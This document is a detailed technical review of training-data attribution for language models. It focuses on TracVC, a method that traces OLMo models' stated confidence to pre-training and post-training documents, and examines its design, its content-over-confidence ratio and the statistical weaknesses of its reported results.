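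Search software uses an inverted index to avoid reading the whole corpus for each query. The index lists every distinct word and the places where it occurs. *String algorithms and data structures* (2008) compares it to a concordance. In the example, the entry for "born" points to the third word of A, and the entry for "Cambridge" points to the fourth and tenth words of B. The software looks up only the query's words and does not read C. According to *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025), Elasticsearch builds this kind of index, with word positions. *Unearthing Large Scale Domain-Specific Knowledge from Public Corpora* (2024) reports that such a search over web pages from 2016 to 2023 takes less than 100 milliseconds.

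Elazar and colleagues used Elasticsearch to index several large text collections for *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), and TracVC uses their index for pre-training data. Building an index of this size can take a few days, and keeping it running is expensive. The index also supports only exact matches, so a search for "confident" misses a document that uses "sure" instead.

After the search, one computes gradients for perhaps a few dozen documents instead of billions. Methods before TracVC also saved work this way. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) count Grosse and colleagues' 2023 study among those that filtered candidates by their words before scoring them.

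OLMoTrace, a tool for the OLMo models, looks for stretches of a model's output that occur word for word in the training data and displays the documents that contain them. It does not use gradients. Searching for arbitrary strings requires an index that preserves the order of the text. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes an index for exact search that is 0.44 times the size of the corpus, or about 12 TB for 28 TB of web text.

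A verbatim match proves that a phrase occurs in a training document, but not that the model produced the phrase because of that document, since the model could have learned it from other documents or put it together from common parts. Xia and colleagues point out that methods like OLMoTrace assume that similar wording makes influence likely, and take no account of the model's internal state. Verbatim matching also works poorly for numerical confidence, because a string like "0.8" occurs in huge numbers of documents, most of which have nothing to do with anyone's confidence.

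### Compressing the gradients

Random projection, which replaces each gradient with a much shorter list of numbers, takes a lot of memory and computation if done naively. The gradient for a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million entries. A random matrix that reduces it to 4,096 numbers would have 69 billion entries, several times the parameter count of an 8-billion-parameter model.

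The original TracIn paper contains a cheaper version, and Chang and colleagues note that LoGra, a method published in 2024 by Choe and colleagues, is equivalent to it. It treats the layer's gradient as a matrix W with 4,096 rows and columns and multiplies it by a small random matrix on each side:

compressed gradient = P₁ W P₂ᵀ

P₁ and P₂ each have 64 rows and 4,096 columns, about 524,000 entries in total. The result has 64 rows and 64 columns, which is again 4,096 numbers. One does not have to compute W, because a layer's gradient is a sum over tokens of products of two vectors, and one can shorten each vector from 4,096 numbers to 64 before multiplying them.

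The projection does not depend on the traced output, so the compressed gradients can be stored and reused for any later question. By contrast, Grosse and colleagues' low-rank approximation requires a new pass over the documents for every new batch of traced outputs.

Chang and colleagues used two-sided projection in TrackStar, the first method in this line of work to search a whole pre-training corpus by gradient. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4 and indexed all 365 million passages. TrackStar converts the gradient of each text z into

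G(z) = R^(−1/2) P (∇L(z) / √V)

and scores a passage by the cosine between its G and that of the traced output. V contains the typical squared size of each gradient entry, which the optimizer records during training. Dividing by its square root prevents a few parameters with large gradients from dominating the score. P is the projection, to 65,536 numbers in all, and R is an approximation of the curvature in the projected space. The finished index took up 87 TB, or about a quarter of a megabyte per passage.

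R mixes two matrices, one computed from training passages and one from the traced outputs themselves. With only the first, many top-ranked passages merely resembled the template of the questions. The second matrix reduces the weight of whatever the traced outputs have in common. This would be a problem for tracing verbalized confidence because all the traced outputs contain the same confidence prompt, so the correction could suppress exactly the documents from which the model learned how to respond to it.

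Heo and colleagues compress gradients further, to one bit per number. Their method first keeps the directions with the highest curvature according to EK-FAC. It then uses principal component analysis to find the combinations of these directions along which the training gradients are largest. These combinations preserve more of the scores than random directions do. Finally, the method stores only the sign of each coordinate and one average size per block of parameters. For example, the coordinates (0.9, −0.3, 0.6) become (+, −, +) with an average size of 0.6. If the traced output has the coordinates (0.5, −0.2, 0.1), the exact dot product is 0.57 and the compressed one is 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.48. Each number is less precise than in 16-bit storage, but the same disk space holds 16 times as many.

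This method shrinks the gradient of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model from 62.4 GB to about 116 KB. At that size, the gradients for a million fine-tuning examples would take up 116 GB, and those for a billion web documents 116 TB. In tests with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, one-bit gradients of 96 KB predicted the results of retraining better than rival compression methods did with 1,536 KB. Retraining the OLMo 2 models was too expensive, so the tests on them measured only how well the compressed scores reproduced the EK-FAC ranking. That is an indirect test, although on GPT-2 the settings that agreed better with EK-FAC also tended to predict retraining better.

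### What the software makes feasible in 2026

Two open-source libraries released in 2026 make such methods much easier to use. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi et al., 2026) can either store compressed gradients on disk for repeated searches or stream through the corpus and save only the scores. Streaming needs little storage and no compression, but users must choose the outputs to trace in advance. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou et al., 2026) is designed for speed and low memory use. It computes dot products from either the per-token vectors or the full gradient matrix, whichever is more efficient for each layer. On average, it processed 3.2 times as much text per second as the fastest competing library.

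The tests differ greatly in scale, and a large model did not always come with a large corpus.

| System | Largest model | Training text processed | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrackStar | 8 billion parameters | 365 million passages, 160 billion tokens | 87 TB |
| One-bit projection | 32 billion parameters | Fine-tuning examples from Tülu 3 | about 116 KB per example |
| Bergson, speed test | 12 billion parameters | 10 million tokens | depends on settings |
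| dattri-LLM, speed test | 110 billion parameters | 512 sequences of 512 tokens | depends on settings |

Liu and colleagues ran attribution on a 110-billion-parameter model with only four Nvidia H200 processors, but they used only about 262,000 tokens of text. The pre-training corpus C4 has roughly 600,000 times as many. A university group can now trace a model's fine-tuning data using gradients, but searching a full pre-training corpus still takes far more computing power.

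Compression also reduces accuracy. Quirke and colleagues retrained GPT-2 on a small corpus 400 times and compared the results with the predictions of several methods. The rank correlation was 0.18 for TrackStar and 0.26 for EK-FAC without compression. MAGIC, which differentiates through the whole training run, reached 0.98. But MAGIC needs the intermediate states of the run. If a model's developers release only its final parameters, analysts can use MAGIC only to trace fine-tuning they do themselves.

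### Stating a fact and influencing an answer

A word search is a safe first step only if the documents that resemble the output are also the ones that influence it. Research on fact tracing, the search for the training documents behind a model's factual answers, gives some reason to doubt that they are. In 2022, Akyürek and colleagues found that BM25, a word-search method, located such documents better than gradient methods did, but the study used only about 300 distractors per question.

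Tests on small sets can be misleading. Chang and colleagues reran TRAK, an earlier method based on projected gradients, in the small setting and obtained a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401. This measure is the average, over all questions, of 1 divided by the rank of the first document that states the fact, so a perfect score is 1. When they searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences instead, TRAK's score fell to 0.001.

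They then compared several methods on 5,415 facts, each written as a prompt and completion, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country: USA". To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved document and recorded how much the probability of the correct completion changed. The table gives the average change over the top ten documents. It also includes Gecko, a model that matches texts by meaning instead of by shared words.

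| Documents searched | Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Fact stated in top ten | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences | BM25 | 0.592 | 77.3% | +0.41% |
| Wikipedia sentences | Gecko | 0.620 | 79.4% | +0.31% |
| Wikipedia sentences | TrackStar | 0.365 | 49.6% | +0.90% |
| All of C4 | BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| All of C4 | Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| All of C4 | TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11% |

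BM25 and Gecko were much better than TrackStar at finding documents that state the fact, but TrackStar's documents had more than twice as much effect on the model. Even the Wikipedia sentences that the dataset lists as stating the fact raised the fact's probability by only 0.52%, less than the sentences TrackStar chose.

The influence test somewhat favours gradient methods, because the effect of one small training step is close to what a gradient comparison predicts. Even so, an unnormalized dot product of gradients mostly found long, irrelevant passages in C4, which raised the probability by just 0.04%. A more serious limitation is that the test measures the effect of training on a document again after the model has been trained. A document that taught the model a fact early on may have little effect the second time, since the model already gives that fact a high probability.

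The passages that TrackStar ranked highest suggest why the two kinds of document differ. For the completion "Disneyland is named after: Walt Disney", the top passage explains that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw. The passage is unrelated to Disneyland, but it also describes a place named after a person. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and the top passage for that answer describes an Ethiopian-born professor who shares only the first name. The model may have guessed the city from the name. Other results are probably noise. For example, the top passage for the founding of Cadillac in Detroit is about a podcast on games and comics.

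Wrong answers, which matter most for studying overconfidence, are even less often stated explicitly in the corpus. Chang and colleagues traced 1,592 wrong answers and found the model's answer stated in one of the top ten passages for only 28.5% of them. Many of those answers were acceptable alternatives, such as "actor" for the comedian and actor Ricky Gervais. If a model gives Cambridge as Babbage's birthplace, the corpus may not contain a document with that claim. The answer could come from the many texts that mention him together with the university.

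The gap between the two kinds of document narrowed as models grew larger and trained for longer, but it did not close. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes corroborative attribution, the search for sources that support an output, from contributive attribution, the study of how training data shaped it. BM25 works well for corroborative attribution. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) found across five tasks that BM25's rankings agree little with those of gradient methods in general.

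### What the candidate set leaves out

The candidate set is the group of documents that retrieval passes on for scoring. An influence method can only rank the documents in this set. If BM25 misses the document that most influenced a confidence statement, gradient-based scoring will not find it, however accurate the scores are. Some candidate will still have the highest score, and it may be mistaken for the most influential document in the corpus.

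This limit is especially serious for verbalized confidence. A model could learn to express high confidence from text like document C in the BM25 example, "I am about ninety percent sure", but a search for the words of the question and answer does not find it. A search for the words of TracVC's confidence prompt, "Provide the probability that your answer is correct", does not find it either, because the two sentences share no words. The prompt's words also narrow the search far less than a name such as "Babbage" does. They are common, so BM25 gives each of them little weight, and many documents on unrelated topics contain several of them.

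Retrieving more documents with BM25 can add only those that share at least one word with the query. Searching by meaning, as Gecko does, could connect "ninety percent sure" with "probability", but in the fact-tracing tests the documents Gecko retrieved had even less effect on the model than those BM25 retrieved. Searching compressed gradients doesn't require shared words, but the compression introduces errors.

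A random sample of the remaining documents could reveal whether the filter misses a large class of influential documents, but it would rarely detect a small one. If 1,000 documents in a corpus of a billion strongly influence a confidence statement, a random sample of 10,000 has only about a 1% chance of containing any of them.

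## How TracVC traces a confidence statement to documents

TracVC, which Xia and colleagues presented at the European Conference on Information Retrieval in 2026, selects candidate documents with a word search and scores their influence with gradients. For each question, it checks which of two small groups of documents has the higher influence scores. One group shares words with the question and answer, and the other shares words with the confidence prompt and the stated confidence. TracVC does not try to find the most influential documents in the whole corpus.

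### From the question to forty candidates

The first of the two prompts reads "Answer the question, give ONLY the answer, no other words or explanation", followed by the question. The model responds to both prompts at temperature 0, which means it always writes its most probable next token, so repeating the test should give the same answer and number. For the question about Babbage's birthplace, the test gives four pieces of text: the question q, the answer a ("Cambridge"), the confidence prompt p and the stated confidence c ("0.8").

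TracVC then runs two BM25 searches. The search for q and a returns the ten best-matching documents, called content-related examples, and the search for p and c returns ten confidence-related examples. Xia and colleagues run both searches separately on the pre-training and post-training data, because the two differ in format and training objective. If both kinds of data are public, each question has 40 candidate documents.

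TracVC searches the pre-training data with an existing index by Elazar and colleagues, and the post-training data with a new index built using the same software. A record can have several fields, such as a user's request and the reply. The searches cover all fields in a mode called "best fields", which ranks a record by its best-matching field. A fine-tuning example whose request closely matches the question can therefore rank high even if its reply has nothing in common with the model's answer.

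The prompt p is always the same, so the query in the confidence search changes only when the model states a different number. If a model states 0.8 for two hundred questions, the software runs the same query each time and returns the same ten documents. The content search uses a new query for every question.

### The two scores

The influence score of a document d is the gradient cosine between the document and the exchange:

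ψ(d | c) = ∇ℓ(w, d) · ∇ℓ(w, (q, a, p, c)) / (‖∇ℓ(w, d)‖ × ‖∇ℓ(w, (q, a, p, c))‖)

Here ℓ is the loss and w stands for the model's input embeddings, the table in its first layer that turns each token into a list of numbers. Unlike the original TracIn, TracVC uses only one checkpoint, the model under study.

A second score leaves out the stated confidence:

ψ¬c(d | c) = ∇ℓ(w, d) · ∇ℓ(w, (q, a, p)) / (‖∇ℓ(w, d)‖ × ‖∇ℓ(w, (q, a, p))‖)

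The candidates stay the same, including those that the search found using c. The document's gradient also stays the same, so only the gradient of the shortened exchange needs recomputing. This variant tests how much the comparison between the two groups depends on the number that the model stated.

An invented example with three texts shows how the score works on input embeddings. Each token has a vector of two numbers, and the table lists the gradient for every token in each text.

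| Token | Exchange | Biography of Babbage | Weather report |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Babbage" | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | absent |
| "Cambridge" | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | absent |
| "probability" | (0, 2) | absent | (0, 1) |
| "chair" | absent | (1, 0) | absent |
| "rain" | absent | absent | (2, 2) |
| Length of the whole gradient | 3.16 | 2 | 3 |
| Dot product with the exchange | | 3 | 2 |
| Gradient cosine with the exchange | | 0.47 | 0.21 |

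If the model does not reuse the embedding table in its output layer, a token that does not occur in a text has a gradient of zero there, so only tokens that occur in both texts can add to the dot product. The biography's dot product of 3 comes entirely from "Babbage". The biography also shares "Cambridge" with the exchange, but the two gradients for that token are at right angles, so they add nothing. "Chair" and "rain" affect the cosine only by making their documents' gradients longer. In real texts, common tokens such as "the" and the comma occur almost everywhere, so scores are rarely exactly zero.

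### Reasons for the design

Xia and colleagues chose cosine similarity instead of TracIn's dot product to reduce the effect of gradient length, which matters when the candidates range from web pages to program code and short chat exchanges.

TracVC's use of the embedding layer is based on *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022), which adapted TracIn to the first layer of text classifiers. It argues that scores from later layers overestimate influence because the effects of different training examples in those layers are large but partly cancel each other out. The first layer suffers less from this problem. Its gradients are also sparse, meaning that most entries are zero, so storing and comparing them takes little memory and computation. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the embedding table has about 410 million entries, roughly 6% of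 a 7-billion-parameter model. A document with 500 distinct tokens has nonzero gradients in at most 500 of the table's 100,000 rows.

*First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* argues that the gradient of an embedding in the first layer can reflect what a text means, and not only which words it contains, because it depends on the whole model. A small change to the vector for "Cambridge" affects the loss through every later layer, where the token interacts with its context. The gradient for "Cambridge" can therefore differ between a text about a birthplace and a text about a boat race. However, a token still counts only if it occurs in both of the texts being compared.

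TracVC searches by words first, so it computes only 40 document gradients per question. Xia and colleagues considered methods that correct for curvature potentially more precise, but wrote that these do not currently scale to models of the size they studied. Grosse and colleagues had applied such a method to a model with 52 billion parameters in 2023, so the claim is too strong in general. It is more accurate for the embedding layer, where *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* calls influence functions computationally infeasible because the embedding table is so large.

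### Details the paper leaves open

The paper does not specify which tokens the loss covers. Its formula refers to the whole exchange (q, a, p, c), but the summary in Xia's doctoral thesis describes the gradient as that of the "confidence output", which would suggest a loss on the tokens of "0.8" alone. The variant without the stated confidence is evidence against this reading, because removing those tokens would leave nothing to compute the loss on. The loss could instead cover every token, or only the tokens that the model wrote, "Cambridge" and "0.8". Fine-tuning software often uses the second option, and the choice affects every score.

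It is also unclear how the method scores preference pairs in the post-training data. A supervised fine-tuning example has one request and one reply, so its loss is easy to define. A preference pair has two replies, but the formula uses only one loss per document, which could come from the preferred reply, the rejected reply or both. If it came from the rejected reply, the method would treat text that training had pushed the model away from as text the model had learned to imitate.

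The reinforcement learning datasets contain prompts with a known solution or a rule for checking the reply, but not the replies that the model wrote and learned from during training. Training therefore did not optimize an ordinary loss on the prompt and its solution. Anyone repeating the study would have to look for these details in the source code that Xia and colleagues released with the paper.

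### Models, questions and computing time

The study covers four model families at several stages of post-training, 11 models in all. Each one is scored with its own parameters.

| Family | Models tested | Pre-training data searched | Post-training data searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | After fine-tuning; final model | Dolma v1.7 | Tülu 2 fine-tuning data, UltraFeedback preference pairs |
| OLMo2-7B | After fine-tuning; after preference optimisation; final model | Dolma v1.7 | Tülu 3 fine-tuning data for OLMo 2, preference pairs, school mathematics problems |
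| OLMo2-13B | After fine-tuning; after preference optimisation; final model | Dolma v1.7 | Tülu 3 fine-tuning data for OLMo 2, preference pairs, harder mathematics problems |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B | After fine-tuning; after preference optimisation; final model | None | Tülu 3 fine-tuning data, preference pairs, mathematics problems and tasks with checkable instructions |

The final OLMo-7B model went through preference optimisation but not reinforcement learning. For models from earlier stages, the data list includes only the post-training datasets used up to that point, so that the search doesn't return documents the model had not yet been trained on. Apparently by mistake, the list names the Llama preference pairs twice for the model after preference optimisation and omits them for the final model, which had also trained on them.

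The questions come from five public datasets. Natural Questions consists of real search queries, SciQ of science exam questions, and TriviaQA of trivia questions. PopQA covers well-known and obscure people, places and works, and TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions. Xia and colleagues randomly selected 1,000 questions from each of the first four datasets and used 817 from TruthfulQA, for a total of 4,817. They used a separate language model, Prometheus-8x7b-v2.0, to check whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer.

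All experiments together took about 642 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 processors, or roughly 27 days on a single one, which is feasible for a university group. The reported results include pre-training documents only for the three final OLMo models, which need 40 scores per question. The other eight models need 20. The total is about 1.35 million scores, not counting the variant without the stated confidence. Each score took less than two seconds on average, even including the time for generating answers.

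### Two questions and their top-ranked documents

The paper traces the model's answers to two questions to the highest-scoring documents. For the first question, "Who was the person who escaped from Alcatraz?", OLMo2-13B answered "John Anglin" with a confidence of 0.8. The highest score among the 20 pre-training candidates was only 0.011 on a scale from −1 to 1, and it went to the documentation of a speech recognition program. The confidence search had found this page, which describes a value for speech confidence "between 0.0 and 1.0", the same range as in the confidence prompt.

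The top post-training document for the same answer scored 0.029. It is a grammar exercise about finding the object of a sentence, and its sample sentence is about a book called *Alcatraz Versus the Evil Librarians*. It counts as content-related because the content search found it, although it has nothing to do with the prison. The table shows the top documents for all three final OLMo models, with the type of example and the influence score.

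| Question | Model | Answer and confidence | Top pre-training document | Top post-training document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcatraz | OLMo2-13B | "John Anglin", 0.8 | Speech recognition manual; confidence-related, 0.011 | Grammar exercise; content-related, 0.029 |
| Alcatraz | OLMo2-7B | "Frank Lee Morris", 0.9 | Text on the Morris family and the escape; content-related, 0.229 | Summary of a text on the V. C. Morris Gift Shop; content-related, 0.130 |
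| Alcatraz | OLMo-7B | "Frank Morris & the Three Stooges", 1.0 | Account of the 1962 escape; content-related, 0.271 | Chat about stating confidence in facts; confidence-related, 0.270 |
| Foxy Brown | OLMo2-13B | "Blaxploitation", 0.9 | Text on women in blaxploitation films; content-related, 0.113 | Program code for an audio effect; confidence-related, 0.106 |
| Foxy Brown | OLMo2-7B | "Rap", 0.9 | Comment on a Foxy Brown song; content-related, 0.472 | Quiz question on the genre of "Boogie Wonderland"; content-related, 0.405 |
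| Foxy Brown | OLMo-7B | "Hip hop and rap", 95% | Question on how to write confidence intervals; confidence-related, 0.353 | Chat about guessing the time; confidence-related, 0.346 |

The second question, "What genre is Foxy Brown?", is ambiguous because Foxy Brown is both a 1974 film and a rapper. The content search includes the model's answer, so the answer affects which documents become candidates. OLMo2-13B answered "Blaxploitation", and its top pre-training document is about such films. OLMo2-7B answered "Rap", and its top document is about the rapper.

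OLMo-7B gave its confidence as "95%", although the prompt specified a number between 0.0 and 1.0. The "95%" became part of the confidence search, which returned a page about the correct notation for a 95% confidence interval. Such an interval expresses the uncertainty of a statistical estimate, but the page covers only which brackets to use. The top-ranked document for OLMo2-13B, a piece of audio code, has even less to do with confidence, though it contains the number 0.0, which also appears in the prompt.

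Only one of the 12 documents shows someone asking a model how likely its answer is to be right. In this chat, the user asks for the capital of Portugal and then for the probability that "Lisbon" is correct, and the assistant puts it at close to 100%. A model could plausibly learn to state high confidence from such examples. The chat scored 0.270 for OLMo-7B's answer about Alcatraz, which the model gave with a confidence of 1.0. The account of the escape scored slightly higher, at 0.271, which made this content-related document the most influential overall. It names John and Clarence Anglin as the men who escaped with Morris, which contradicts the part of the answer about the Three Stooges, a comedy act.

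Xia and colleagues conclude from these cases that training examples unrelated to a question can affect a model's confidence through superficial cues, such as the word "confidence". The scores are consistent with this, but two questions out of 4,817 are too few to show how often it happens.

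## Content groundness and the values measured

For each question put to one of the final OLMo models, TracVC computes 20 influence scores for content-related documents and 20 for confidence-related ones. Xia and colleagues first compared the two groups by highest score and by mean score. For OLMo2-13B, the highest-scoring document was usually confidence-related, but the content-related documents had the higher mean. Xia and colleagues then introduced the content-over-confidence ratio (ccr), and they base most of the paper's conclusions on it.

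### The highest score and the mean score

A chart in the paper shows where the highest-scoring of the 40 documents came from. The table lists the chart's percentages in legend order and adds a total for the confidence-related documents.

| Source of the top document | OLMo2-13B | OLMo2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, content-related | 21.1% | 34.4% | 20.7% |
| Pre-training, confidence-related | 54.3% | 11.5% | 15.1% |
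| Post-training, content-related | 18.9% | 26.2% | 18.0% |
| Post-training, confidence-related | 5.7% | 27.9% | 46.2% |
| All confidence-related | 60.0% | 39.4% | 61.3% |

A document chosen at random from the 40 would be confidence-related half the time. The share of confidence-related documents is about ten percentage points above that level for OLMo2-13B and OLMo-7B, and about ten points below it for OLMo2-7B. According to the paper's text, more than half of OLMo-7B's top documents are confidence-related documents from the pre-training data. If the percentages follow the legend, that group makes up only 15.1%, and confidence-related documents exceed half only when both sources are combined.

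Xia and colleagues also summarize each group of ten documents by its mean score, which they plot for every question. They report that the content-related means are higher for OLMo2-13B, though many are relatively low. They write that this contradicts the result for the top documents and warn that looking only at the most influential document can be misleading.

The two results are compatible. Suppose that, for one question, three content-related documents score 0.04, 0.03 and 0.02, and three confidence-related documents score 0.10, 0.05 and −0.12. The top document is confidence-related, but the content-related mean is higher, 0.03 against 0.01, because the score of −0.12 lowers the confidence-related mean. A negative score means that a small training step on the document would make the model worse at predicting the exchange. The paper does not report whether such low scores explain the pattern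 in OLMo2-13B.

### Counting wins and losses

Content groundness is Xia and colleagues' name for the property that content-related training data influences the confidence statement more than confidence-related data does. To measure it, they compare every content-related document with every confidence-related document for the same question. The content-related document wins if its score is higher and loses if its score is lower. The ratio divides all wins by all losses:

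ccr = Σᵢ [number of pairs with ψ(t | cᵢ) > ψ(f | cᵢ)] / Σᵢ [number of pairs with ψ(t | cᵢ) < ψ(f | cᵢ)]

Here i runs over the questions, t is a content-related document, f is a confidence-related document, and ψ is the gradient cosine. With ten documents of each kind, every question contributes 100 pairs, so the 4,817 questions give 481,700 pairs for each source of training data. A ratio above 1 means that the content-related document has the higher gradient cosine more often than the confidence-related document does.

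The ratio and the mean can rank the two groups differently. With content-related scores of 0.30, 0.02 and 0.02 and confidence-related scores of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, the content-related mean is 0.113, more than twice the confidence-related mean of 0.05. But the 0.30 document wins only three comparisons, and the two 0.02 documents lose three each, so ccr is 3/6, or 0.5. The example with the −0.12 document has the same number of wins and losses.

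Xia and colleagues chose this measure to limit the effect of extreme scores while still using all ten documents. But the ratio discards the size of every difference, so a difference of 0.001 counts as much as one of 0.4. If the document with 0.30 were the main source of the model's confidence, the ratio would not show it. The mean would be a better guide to a group's joint effect if the scores were unnormalized influence estimates, since those add up across documents. Gradient cosines don't, because they leave out the lengths of the documents' gradients.

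Negative scores complicate the definition further. A document with a score of −0.01 beats one with −0.12, although the second has a stronger effect in the opposite direction. A win means that a document's gradient is better aligned with that of the exchange, which doesn't always mean the document has more influence. This problem can arise in practice, since the charts for all three final models extend below zero.

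Content groundness is a ratio of wins to losses, so a value of 0.78 means that content-related documents win 78 pairs for every 100 they lose. Leaving out ties, their share of pairs won is ccr / (1 + ccr), which is 44% for a ratio of 0.78. The paper's introduction describes content groundness as a "proportion of cases", and Xia's doctoral thesis calls it a proportion of test cases, but a proportion of 0.78 would mean that content-related documents dominate in 78% of cases. Ratios are also not symmetric around 1. Swapping wins and losses turns 0.78 into 1/0.78, or 1.28, rather than 1.22.

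Xia and colleagues use the ratio only for large sets of questions. They consider it unsuitable for single answers because individual influence scores are noisy and sometimes predict the effect of retraining poorly. Combining thousands of questions reduces random noise but cannot correct an error that raises or lowers the scores of one whole group.

### Results for the final models

The table gives the ratio for all questions together, the share of pairs that content-related documents won, and the lowest and highest ratios among the five question sets.

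| Model | Training data | ccr | Pairs won by content | Range across question sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | Pre-training | 0.75 | 43% | 0.71–0.84 |
| OLMo2-13B | Post-training | 0.80 | 44% | 0.74–0.85 |
| OLMo2-13B | Both | 0.78 | 44% | 0.74–0.84 |
| OLMo2-7B | Pre-training | 1.12 | 53% | 1.01–1.43 |
| OLMo2-7B | Post-training | 1.72 | 63% | 1.63–1.85 |
| OLMo2-7B | Both | 1.42 | 59% | 1.32–1.56 |
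| OLMo-7B | Pre-training | 1.11 | 53% | 0.95–1.30 |
| OLMo-7B | Post-training | 1.22 | 55% | 1.15–1.29 |
| OLMo-7B | Both | 1.16 | 54% | 1.05–1.27 |

The combined values probably also include comparisons between a pre-training document and a post-training one. Adding up the wins and losses of the two separate comparisons would give OLMo2-7B a ratio of about 1.38, not the reported 1.42.

Most of these differences are small. The share of pairs won is 0.56 in favour of confidence-related documents for OLMo2-13B, and in favour of content-related documents it is 0.59 for OLMo2-7B and 0.54 for OLMo-7B. This share is the same statistic as the area under the ROC curve, so the influence scores separate the two groups of documents about as weakly as stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones in Cacioli's test (0.554).

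If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a share of 44% would mean the group averages were 0.22 standard deviations apart, and a share of 59% would mean they were 0.31 apart. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. Only the post-training result for OLMo2-7B, at 0.48, is close to medium.

The direction of the effect is more consistent than its size. For OLMo2-13B, the ratio is below 1 on all five question sets for both data sources. For OLMo2-7B, it is always above 1, though only just for pre-training data on SciQ (1.01) and PopQA (1.02). The question sets are not independent tests, because the confidence search varies only with the stated number. If a model answered almost every confidence prompt with 0.8 or 0.9, its ratio for the pre-training data would depend on about twenty confidence-related documents, however many questions it answered.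 Chance features of those documents would affect all five question sets in the same way.

The paper's significance test doesn't resolve this. Xia and colleagues put a ratio in brackets if the mean scores of the two groups do not differ significantly, and the only ccr value in brackets is the 0.95 for OLMo-7B on SciQ. Because the test compares the means, a ratio also appears without brackets if the means differ significantly in the opposite direction to the ratio. This matters for OLMo2-13B, where the means reportedly favour content-related documents. The test also uses so much data that very small differences are significant. For example, the 1.02 on PopQA has no brackets, although content-related documents scored higher in only 50.5% of the pairs.

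The result depends on the choice of summary measure for two of the three models. OLMo2-13B relies more on confidence-related documents according to the top documents and the ratio, but not according to the means. OLMo-7B relies more on content-related documents according to the ratio, although 61% of its top documents are confidence-related. Only OLMo2-7B relies more on content-related documents according to all three measures.

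Xia and colleagues say the threshold for trustworthy confidence is subjective and suggest that a ratio of 1.2 might be too low for medicine. A ratio of 1.2 corresponds to winning 54.5% of pairs. The paper compares the ratio with accuracy but not with calibration error, so there is no evidence yet that a model with a higher ratio states more reliable confidence.

The preprint's abstract describes the confidence-related documents that often influence OLMo2-13B as "lexically unrelated" to the question. The abstract that Xia and colleagues supplied for the conference programme describes them as "semantically unrelated". The experiment supports "lexically" better, because Xia and colleagues used a word search to sort the documents into groups and checked the meaning only of the examples shown in the paper.

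### Model size

One of the paper's main claims is that larger models are not more content-grounded. OLMo2-13B has a combined ratio of 0.78, while both 7-billion-parameter models are above 1. Xia and colleagues suggest an untested explanation, which is that larger models have more capacity and may therefore be more sensitive to superficial patterns, such as phrases that express certainty, while smaller models rely more directly on content.

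OLMo2-13B is evidence that a larger model need not have a higher ratio, but one model isn't enough to show that the ratio falls with size. Its share of pairs won is 10 points below that of the lower 7-billion-parameter model, and the two 7-billion-parameter models themselves differ by 5 points. With only one 13-billion-parameter model, there is no way to tell how much models of that size differ from each other. The versions of OLMo2-13B from earlier stages of post-training don't help much, since they all come from the same pre-training run.

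Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B also fits the capacity explanation poorly. Its ratios on post-training data are roughly between 0.90 and 1.00, compared with 1.72 for OLMo2-7B and 1.22 for OLMo-7B. A difference of about one billion parameters is unlikely to explain that gap. The model's family, its training data or the documents the search returned seem at least as likely to matter.

OLMo2-7B and OLMo2-13B are the best pair for studying the effect of model size because they are from the same generation, and the paper lists the same pre-training corpus and fine-tuning data for both. But the comparison uses different candidate documents whenever the two models give different answers or confidence values. If the models generally give different confidence values, part of the gap between their ratios could come from the search results.

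The scores of OLMo2-13B are also much closer to zero. For pre-training data, its mean scores per question stay within about 0.1 of zero, while those of OLMo2-7B reach about 0.4, so more of its wins and losses may depend on tiny differences. Scoring both models on one fixed set of documents would show how much the search contributes. Adding the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that Heo and colleagues used would provide a third size.

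### Accuracy and correct answers

Xia and colleagues also tested whether the ratio is higher where a model answers more questions correctly. They calculated the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. They first compared the ratio for each question set with the model's accuracy on that set. In a second analysis, they split each set into correctly and incorrectly answered questions and calculated the ratio for each part. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least as strong as the one observed if the two quantities were unrelated.

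| Model | Ratio and accuracy of the question set | Ratio and correctness of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.338 (p = 0.170) | 0.530 (p = 0.001) |
| OLMo2-7B | −0.185 (p = 0.462) | −0.024 (p = 0.891) |
| OLMo-7B | −0.358 (p = 0.144) | 0.116 (p = 0.501) |

Xia and colleagues find no significant correlation between content groundness and accuracy and conclude that the two are not correlated, but the data is too limited to support that conclusion. The p-values imply 18 data points per model, but these come from only five question sets. Each set appears three times with the same accuracy (for pre-training data, post-training data and both), and the other three points are totals over all sets. With five independent points, a correlation would have to exceed 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so a moderate relationship could easily go unnoticed.

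The paper's introduction states as a general finding that content groundness is higher on correctly answered questions, but the correlation is significant only for OLMo2-13B, as Xia and colleagues acknowledge later. The p-value of 0.001 is calculated as if 36 overlapping data points were independent. They again come from five question sets, so the evidence is weaker than it appears. Even on correct answers, the ratios for OLMo2-13B remain below 1, with all values in the chart between roughly 0.70 and 0.90.

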